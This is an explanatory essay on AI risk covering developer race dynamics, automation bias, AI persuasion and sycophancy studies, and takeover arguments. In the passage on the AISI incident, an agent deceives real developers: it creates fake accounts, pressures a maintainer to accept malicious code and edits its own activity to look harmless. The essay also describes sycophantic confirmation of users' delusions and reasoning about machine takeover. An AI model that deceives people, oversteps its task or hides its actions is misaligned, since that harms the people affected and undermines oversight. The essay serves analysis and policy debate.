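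Anthropic cited competition when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the earlier policy, it would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped this pledge, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped and others didn't, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

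Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with competitors. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but they didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards looked impossible for one company to build alone.

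The new policy still includes promises to delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will hold back a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It will also hold back if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained that risk and it hasn't yet matched them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company didn't lower any of its safeguards, though GovAI's first reaction was rather negative.

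Anthropic's argument describes the table accurately, but any of its competitors could make the same argument. It is also most convincing to a company that believes it is the careful one, and a company is not an impartial judge of its own carefulness. The promises depend on knowing how far ahead competitors are and how safe their systems are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. If every company adopted the same policy, all of them could be willing to wait for each other but still go ahead, because none could see that the others were willing.

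### Stopping together

Scientists have jointly paused research before. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. They could identify each other and meet in one place, and they probably had much less money at stake than AI companies do.

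The unilateralist's curse can also block an agreement to stop. Bostrom and colleagues apply it to cases where any one party can block what everyone else wants, as a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto. If a pause requires all ten developers to sign, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause has a 40% chance of failing. A pause that takes effect when eight have signed is much more likely to happen, but the two that stay out may gain the most from the others' restraint. A law would avoid this difficulty within one country.

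In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that several leading companies, including his own, then signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next model from November to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future models. He said the training delay was a precaution and not a response to a particular safety problem, and he called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

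Based on the numbers in the table, a firm should not slow down alone, yet Anthropic accepted what Amodei called "costly delays" less than two weeks after it first sold shares to the public. The table has only two options and one round, whereas a real company can delay a little, watch what its rivals do and decide again. It may also gain customers or staff by looking careful. Anthropic will review the delay in January and extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. So far, a leading company has been willing to give up six weeks, but nobody knows what it would do if a competitor were about to overtake it.

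Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's safety practices, a strategy he calls a race to the top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices persuaded them, and he says those companies then usually become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to do the same. He argues that it could set a good example from second place. A company in second place would get less attention, but it would also put less pressure on the others to hurry.

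### Trusting a machine that is usually right

People also make dangerous decisions when they have no competitor to worry about. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a room and then staged a fire, with smoke and an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. The volunteers may have assumed that a university wouldn't put them in real danger, but those who had seen the robot guide people badly still gave that evidence very little weight.

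Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It can grow out of sensible habits. Suppose an electricity company has an employee review every disconnection its AI system proposes, and the system is wrong once in 200 cases. She reviews 2,000 cases a month and spends five minutes on each. She therefore spends about 167 hours to catch ten mistakes, or nearly 17 hours for each one, so her manager could reasonably tell her to check less carefully.

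If the system improves until it is wrong once in 2,000 cases, she will need about 167 hours to catch one mistake. The better the system gets, the harder it is to justify checking it, but the remaining mistakes may be just as serious. One could cut off a customer who relies on a ventilator. The company could concentrate the checks on cases where a mistake would be worst, if someone can tell in advance which cases those are.

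Another remedy is to ask several machines. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this by having 15 models vote on the answers to legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes couldn't reveal which one. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A lawyer who asked several of them about a difficult point could easily take a shared mistake for confirmation.

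Spitz (2026), a futurist, worries that people who hand their decisions to machines will lose the skill to make them. He calls over-trust a form of "superstupidity" and suggests that it could be as dangerous as superintelligence. His essay is an opinion piece with no data, but if he is right, after two years of approving disconnections without reading them, the reviewer might no longer notice a bad one when she did read it.

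Experts also make ordinary mistakes. In 2026, misconfigured tests let AI models reach the systems of real organisations. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* lists four leading companies that have reported since July that models did things during tests that their developers had not planned or had forbidden.

### Is human frailty the whole problem?

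If human mistakes cause so much of the danger, perhaps curbing them would be enough, and nobody would need to study superintelligence in particular. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) combine versions of this idea from press interviews and opinion pieces into the argument from human frailty. Frailty here means the ordinary limitations of people, groups and organisations, such as ignorance, bias, selfishness and weakness of will. Slightly simplified, the argument goes as follows.

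1. AI can threaten human survival only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, we can reduce the threat by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. We have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios involving superintelligence or a machine takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise. Researchers working separately might each act sensibly but produce results that are dangerous only when combined. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate, or combining results carelessly, is also a kind of frailty. But if every path to disaster counts as frailty by definition, the premise is trivially true, and the advice to reduce frailty amounts to advice to prevent disasters. That advice is useful only if someone specifies which failures to prevent, which may require studying the superintelligence scenarios that, according to the argument,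 people should neglect.

The race between the two firms raises the same difficulty. Each firm reasons correctly from the numbers it has. We can call the result a collective frailty, but training the executives to be wiser or less biased wouldn't change it. To change it, they would need a rule or some way to check on each other.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Without human error there might be no danger, but people can only reduce error, and that may not be enough. If training cut each of the ten developers' chance of misjudging the project from 5% to 1%, the chance that one of them went ahead would still be 9.6%. If the number of developers grew to fifty, that chance would rise back to about 39%. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligent machine. They also point out that Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, both leading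 AI researchers, disagree so widely about the risk that at least one set of experts must be fundamentally wrong.

A defender of the argument would do better to drop the word "only". She could say that whatever goals a superintelligent machine might have, people have to make a long series of decisions before it can hurt anyone. They have to build it, connect it to things, and ignore whatever goes wrong. Measures against recklessness apply to all of these decisions, help with present-day harms, and don't depend on predictions about a machine nobody has seen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) similarly argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice".

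This is a good case for starting with human recklessness, but it doesn't show that addressing recklessness is enough. Zvi agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that it would be enough for much more powerful ones. Swoboda and colleagues discuss a related argument, that people will have several opportunities to stop a dangerous superintelligence. They think the opportunities before it exists are more promising than those afterwards, because such a machine could probably acquire resources and influence people without permission. The simplest advice of this kind comes from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote of an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "don't build one." One developer can easily follow this advice, but it protects everyone only if every developer able to build the machine follows it, including the most optimistic.

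Human foolishness might also get in a machine's way. In The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (2023), Adam Elkus complains that in stories about AI takeovers, people's folly only helps the machine. A machine without a body would depend on people to carry out its plans, as Vladimir Putin did when he planned the invasion of Ukraine in near isolation and his subordinates told him what he wanted to hear. Elkus notes that Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to trick the software that manages them, and that American health officials couldn't even get the public to wear masks. He imagines a machine that simulates a takeover and finds that people would cheat it and keep defying its predictions. It still wants to conquer, but decides to start with the easier task of acquiring a social media company.

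Elkus doesn't claim that this refutes the fear of AI. His argument applies best to plans that need many people to do as they are told. The mask campaign is also worrying because a plan to keep people safe from machines might need just as much cooperation. A machine that needed only one helper could keep asking people unless someone stopped it. If 1,000 people each had a 1 in 200 chance of agreeing, the chance of at least one agreeing would be more than 99%.

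## How easily can machines manipulate people?

The number of people a machine would have to ask before one agreed depends partly on how persuasive it is. People confided in machines long before machines were good at conversation. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that looked for keywords in what a person typed and used simple rules to turn the person's words into a response. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might ask how long she had been unhappy. When it found no keyword, it replied with a stock phrase such as "Please go on."

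Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, so she must have known how simple it was. Yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed looking through everyone's conversations with ELIZA, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Both incidents still bothered him ten years later, when he described them in *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

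ELIZA didn't try to change the secretary's mind, told her nothing false and probably did her no harm. Current systems can persuade, mislead and harm people, but evidence that they do one of these isn't evidence that they do the others. A chatbot can use only facts to persuade a smoker to quit. It can make false claims that nobody believes. It can also hurt someone without changing her mind, by agreeing with a belief she would be better off without. So the three are worth examining separately.

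### Machines against human persuaders

Francesco Salvi and colleagues, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model, online. In half of the conditions, the opponent received personal information about the participant and could tailor arguments to it. Each condition had 150 debates.

With the personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds that a participant would agree more with her opponent afterwards by 81.7%, compared with ordinary debates between people. If a participant had a 50% chance of moving towards a human opponent, this increase would give her about a 64.5% chance of moving towards GPT-4. That figure is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of about 56% to 72%. Without the personal information, the odds were only 21.3% higher, a difference that could easily have been luck. Human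 debaters got no significant benefit from knowing about their opponents.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, the models moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

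That study had no human persuaders to compare the models with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with highly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated one of ten UK policy positions, had a text conversation with either a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated the position again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human.

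| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
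| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues themselves, and the most persuasive debater won £1,000. The coaching tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

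The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Participants lose nothing by moving a slider on a survey, so the researchers also tested whether people could be persuaded to give away money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

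A pound is not much to give away, and all these contests took place in text, which suits a language model much better than it suits a canvasser. Hackenburg and colleagues say that people might do better face to face, or with someone who already knows and trusts them. Still, a great deal of ordinary persuasion now happens in text between strangers, including in an electricity company's customer service chat.

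### Speed, training and personal data

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers made some of the models answer at roughly the debaters' speed and length. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

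When the AI had to be brief, participants rated it nearly 12 points lower on both strong arguments and teaching them something, but about 7 points lower on making them feel understood. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims per conversation predicted persuasiveness very closely. The models seem to persuade people by making more claims to support their position, and less by charm or psychological insight.

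In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models eight persuasive strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best. It shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some of the psychological strategies did worse than the plain instruction.

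Training a model to persuade also made it more persuasive. The researchers used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would move a participant. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the second model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o was in August 2024. Larger models were also more persuasive, but ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 points. The effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

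Small models pose a safety problem because someone can train a model that runs on a laptop to be persuasive. The few companies with the largest models can't prevent this by supervising their own customers.

Personal data mattered much less than people tend to fear. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model a participant's stated opinions, or training it on details such as age and political party, added about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. Salvi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but their experiment was far smaller, and its results were very uncertain both with and without personal data. The larger experiments are better evidence about political arguments with strangers. They don't show what a system could do with years of someone's private messages, and knowing the name of a customer's bank may help a fraudster in ways it wouldn't help a debater.

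### Many claims, some of them false

Persuading people with facts is respectable only if the facts are true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study, using a model with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. About 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%.

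The study also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move people by about 16 points. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% for the average system. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. In one condition, the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up. It made slightly more false claims than a model they had told to use information, but it was no more persuasive. So a company could probably make a machine that is both honest and persuasive if it checked the machine's claims.

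The company would have to check the persuader's claims, because the person hearing them mostly can't. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had "lied or made things up". Participants felt they had learned a lot just as often from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Whether this is manipulation depends on why a large number of claims is persuasive, which Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell from their data. Each claim might add a little to the case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Either would be fairly close to rational persuasion. But people might also treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. That shortcut is sensible with other people, because someone who can produce 37 relevant facts from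 memory usually knows the subject. It is less reliable with a language model, which can produce 37 relevant claims for almost any position, including the opposite one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind count persuasion as rational only if it survives the person's own scrutiny, a test that is hard to apply to these conversations. A customer who hears 37 claims about her electricity bill in 14 minutes could in principle scrutinise them all, but at two minutes a claim this would take her about an hour and a quarter, and the call would be over by then.

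### Machines that agree

A machine can also mislead people by agreeing with them. People often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, and training on those ratings is one source of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes experiments in which people got advice about a conflict with someone else from either a sycophantic model or one that wasn't. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair the conflict afterwards. They also trusted the model more, thought its answers were better and were more likely to say they would use it again.

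The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may be why its users were less inclined to apologise, though the analysis was only exploratory. The effect wasn't limited to lonely people or those who knew little about technology.

A company can also study the conversations people have outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude from a week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They call these outcomes disempowerment.

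To protect users' privacy, models read the conversations. A small model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from "none" to "severe". In a check, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 of these every day. The risk varied with the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

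In the riskiest conversations about beliefs, Claude usually confirmed what users already suspected and seldom invented anything. A user would typically suggest that colleagues or the government were watching her, ask whether she was crazy, and receive a reply such as "CONFIRMED" or "100% certain". She would then bring more evidence, which Claude also confirmed. In other conversations, users had Claude write complete messages to partners and relatives, and sent them word for word.

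In 0.048% of all conversations, there were signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018%, signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Some who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most users who had adopted a conspiracy theory continued to believe it.

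We can't tell from this study how much harm Claude caused. Someone who already thought her colleagues were spying on her might have confronted them anyway, and the study has no comparison group to show how often that happens. It may also miss many cases, since most people who regret following a chatbot's advice presumably don't go back and tell the chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which also provided the conversations and the model that judged them.

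Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk of disempowering them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model of the kind that developers use to score answers during training. They had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with the greater potential to disempower the user. A company that trains its assistant to please people could therefore end up with one that confirms their delusions, even though nobody at the company wants that. Among conversations that users rated, the share with a moderate or severe risk grew between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the reason may be that different people were giving feedback.

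It feels odd to call it manipulation when a machine gives users the confirmation they ask for. A friend who agrees with everything isn't usually trying to manipulate anyone. But if the friend's employer earned more money the longer the conversations lasted, people would probably start to question the friend's motives.

### Two strangers who agreed with each other

In July 2026 an AI agent schemed against real people, although nobody had asked it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could break into a simulated computer network. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' anti-hacking filters off. It counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

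In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review each other's work. It researched the project's maintainers and created several false identities to pressure one of them. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

One of the people who challenged it was Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student* carries a Reuters interview with him. He had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for useful work to put on his GitHub page when he noticed the code and posted a warning. The account that had submitted the code replied that it was harmless. A second account, run by the same agent, then agreed with the first and explained Demir's supposed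 mistake in detail. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one of the agent's complaints: "I don't think your warning is fair".

The second account made Demir doubt his analysis for a while, according to *Не думав, що ШІ здатен брехати розробникам* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the interview. He checked the code again and stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change. Demir had assumed he was dealing with a human hacker, because he didn't think an AI could lie to real developers.

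In the earlier simulated blackmail tests, the people whom models deceived were fictional. Here AISI had told the agent to solve a difficult task and had not told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how often agents would do this elsewhere. It found no evidence of real harm. Anthropic reviewed the case in October and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

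Models that can beat world champions in debate failed to get one change past a student and a volunteer. One case can't establish why, but Demir had an advantage that participants in the persuasion experiments lacked, because he could check the two accounts' claims against the code and knew enough to tell whether it contained hidden malware. Someone deciding what to think about immigration has nothing similar to check. Demir also happened to have a free week. AISI thought the margin had been narrow in several of the cases, because human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, had stopped the agents.

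### What lasts, and what happens outside the laboratory

Political scientists have long doubted that short persuasive messages change much in the real world, and AI persuasion may have the same limits. Its effects fade. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 people from their contests, five to ten months after the conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

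An effect of 1.9 points after a single short conversation is still surprising, but few people will choose to have one. The participants were paid to talk about politics with a stranger for 15 minutes. If one voter in twenty had such a conversation, the average opinion of all voters would differ by about 0.1 points several months later. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, and millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, but nobody has tested whether the effects add up.

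This is a good reason not to expect chatbots to take over elections by the force of their arguments, but it is less reassuring about influence that has to work only once. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on what people chose to give from a new bonus, but Save the Children still had the original donations. A maintainer who approves malicious code may regret it an hour later, but by then thousands of people may have installed it. If the kindly voice at the electricity company makes a customer doubt herself until the deadline for complaints has passed, regaining her confidence later won't let her complain.

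Persuasive machines can also do good. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a version of GPT-4 that argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the change lasted at least two months. This was impressive because conspiracy theories have a reputation for resisting argument. The same ability to produce relevant facts on demand probably helped a lot, since few people can answer a believer's specific points about a particular theory.

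Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study alongside a 2026 paper by Costello and others, which found that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Whether a model weakens or strengthens such beliefs depends on what someone has told it to argue, or on what its training has made it inclined to confirm, so the same product may talk people out of conspiracy theories at one time and reply "CONFIRMED" at another.

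A fair comparison would also include the human persuasion that machines replace. Much political campaigning by humans is selective or misleading, and some of the models in the 2026 contests were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. A voter who asks an accurate chatbot about a tax proposal may be better off than one who reads a leaflet, but voters can't easily tell which chatbots are accurate.

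### Labels and slower machines

The evidence so far suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine does little to protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Their own experiments didn't test this, because they didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI. A label doesn't make an argument weaker, and people prone to automation bias might even trust the message more because of it. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program, so she would have learned nothing from a label.

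Labels could still help by showing when several opinions come from one source. Demir was briefly shaken because two people seemed to have looked at the code and reached the same conclusion. If he had known that one agent was writing both sets of comments, he would have had no reason to give the second set any extra weight. People reasonably give more weight to several independent opinions than to one, and a machine can fake any number of them. A rule requiring accounts to be labelled with who or what runs them would prevent this, if anybody could enforce it against an agent that lies about its identity. GitHub suspended the false accounts, but only after AISI had told it about them.

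Knowing the subject seems to offer a little protection, though nobody can know a lot about every subject a chatbot might bring up. In the 2026 contests, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

Slowing the machine down would probably do more. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it was no more persuasive than a coached debater. A regulator could in theory require something similar for political conversations, or a company could limit its system to three claims at a time and link each one to a source. Even with such limits, the AI would still be as persuasive as a very good debater, and it could talk to a million people at once. A delay of 92 seconds would also annoy customers who want a quick answer about a tax form.

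### What Article 5 forbids

European law takes a different approach and forbids certain kinds of influence outright. Article 5 of the AI Act contains two relevant bans. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if all of these conditions are met:

1. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
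2. It does this by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
3. She takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The other ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

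The words "or the effect" mean that a company can't always excuse itself by saying its system learned the behaviour on its own. If the electricity company's system talks a pensioner out of a complaint and she then can't afford to heat her home, the company may be liable even if no manager planned it. The word "purposefully" makes liability less certain under the first ban, since lawyers could argue about whose purpose counts when a model has picked up a technique in training. The second ban doesn't contain that word, but the pensioner would have to show that the system exploited her age or her poverty.

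Much of what researchers have measured would probably fall outside both bans. If a chatbot moves a voter ten points on housing policy with many half-checked claims, its influence may be improper, but a significant harm would be hard to identify. Sycophancy fits the first ban badly because agreeing with someone isn't obviously a technique for deceiving them. The second ban may cover sycophancy toward vulnerable users. About one conversation in 300 in Sharma and colleagues' sample showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, but many of these users were in a crisis, such as a bereavement. Grief is neither an age nor a disability, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as a social situation.

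Even when the law clearly applies, a violation may be hard to prove. An experiment with a control group can show that a machine changed the opinions of several thousand people on average, but not that a particular person would otherwise have decided differently, which the first ban requires. Most of the users who adopted a distorted belief after talking to Claude never expressed regret, so they are unlikely to report it to a regulator. Somebody would have to search the conversations for such cases. Sharma and colleagues did this with Anthropic's help, but an electricity company whose complaints had just halved might be less willing to cooperate.

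## Does it matter that we cannot understand how a machine thinks?

If the electricity company did open its records, an investigator could read what its system had said to customers but not learn why. Suppose she finds a call in which the system told a woman, in a kindly voice, that the woman had seemed a little confused lately. An engineer may one day be able to trace the calculation that produced that sentence. But the investigator might also wonder whether the kindness meant anything, and what the system would have done if the woman had started to cry. People answer questions like these about each other every day while knowing nothing about neurons, because they live in much the same way as the people they are trying to understand. The machine does not live that way, so an engineer could trace every step of its calculation and still not know whether to expect pity from it.

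### A lion that could talk

Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a talking lion comes from *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Shortly before it, he describes a traveller in a country with entirely strange traditions. She has mastered the language but doesn't understand the people, and Wittgenstein adds that not knowing what they say to themselves isn't the reason. Hearing their private thoughts wouldn't help her much, because she lacks the background that gives those thoughts their sense, such as what people there find shameful and what they do when somebody dies. Wittgenstein called this kind of shared background a form of life.

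According to *Dismissing the Moral Sceptic*, Wittgenstein thought that people presuppose that others have minds rather than infer it, and that the rest of their language depends on this presupposition. A father who sees his daughter fall and scream doesn't reason from the scream to the pain. This may be why people understand each other so well on so little evidence. It also suggests that they will be bad at understanding a machine that uses the same words, because they will take for granted what they ought to work out.

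Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. A language model is an unusual case of this problem, because it can discuss human jokes and funerals at length. When a company's system apologises to a customer for keeping her waiting, she understands every word. But unlike a human clerk, who would have stood in queues himself, the system has never waited for anything, and it isn't clear what its apology expresses, if anything.

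The philosopher John Harris, who co-wrote the paper on Shylock's appeal, returned to the subject in *Reading The Minds of Those Who Never Lived* (2019), which cites the lion. *Other Minds, Other Intelligences* (Nyholm, 2019), a reply to Harris, describes Harris's topic as mind-reading in both directions, with people trying to read artificial minds and artificial minds trying to read people. Harris also asks how people might convince a superintelligent AI to give them moral consideration. To do that, they would need to know what would persuade it, and the machine is much better placed to learn this about them.

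Nyholm agrees that superintelligent AI is fascinating to speculate about, but he thinks two other issues are more pressing: people's habit of attributing minds to robots with very limited AI, and whether such robots deserve moral consideration. The habit is strong. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box, and all but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people. Weizenbaum's secretary wanted privacy while she used a program that mostly rearranged her own sentences.

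Today's systems are neither superintelligent nor very limited, so both worries apply to them. A customer can overestimate a system by assuming that its kindly voice belongs to a person, or underestimate it by assuming that a mere program couldn't be working around her objections. Nyholm's point matters more for her safety at the moment, because a system doesn't have to be highly intelligent to mislead someone who imagines most of its personality.

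### Are machines that learned from people alien?

The lion doesn't understand us either, and its mind wasn't made from human writing. A mind that was might be much easier to understand, though Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think otherwise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the central argument of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* roughly as follows.

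1. Anything like current training methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What a system with such drives most wants will be a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. So if people build superintelligence with these methods, they will end up with a world they would consider almost worthless.

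Carlsmith is unsure about the first premise because models learn human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, so those concepts are available to shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't have made people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene. But Carlsmith admits that a system can know what honesty means without caring about it.

Carlsmith also complains that pessimists count the evidence on one side only. In 2023, strange and hostile messages from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, alarmed people, and many took them as a sign that AI would be hard to align. Carlsmith argues that anyone who counts Sydney as evidence for that view should count the rarity of similar cases since then as evidence against it. The models that have deceived people or resisted being switched off have mostly done so for reasons people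 can follow, such as finishing a task. He knew of no case where a model schemed because it wanted something really strange. But he finds it plausible that a proper understanding of models would reveal alien motives. In a talk in December 2025, he read out a model's private reasoning from an OpenAI study of scheming. The phrase "they parted illusions" keeps recurring in it for no obvious reason. By then he worked for Anthropic, though he said he was speaking only for himself.

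In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) make the best case that models are human-like. They propose that a model first learns to simulate all sorts of characters, real and fictional, because it can't otherwise predict what people will write. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly talk to that character.

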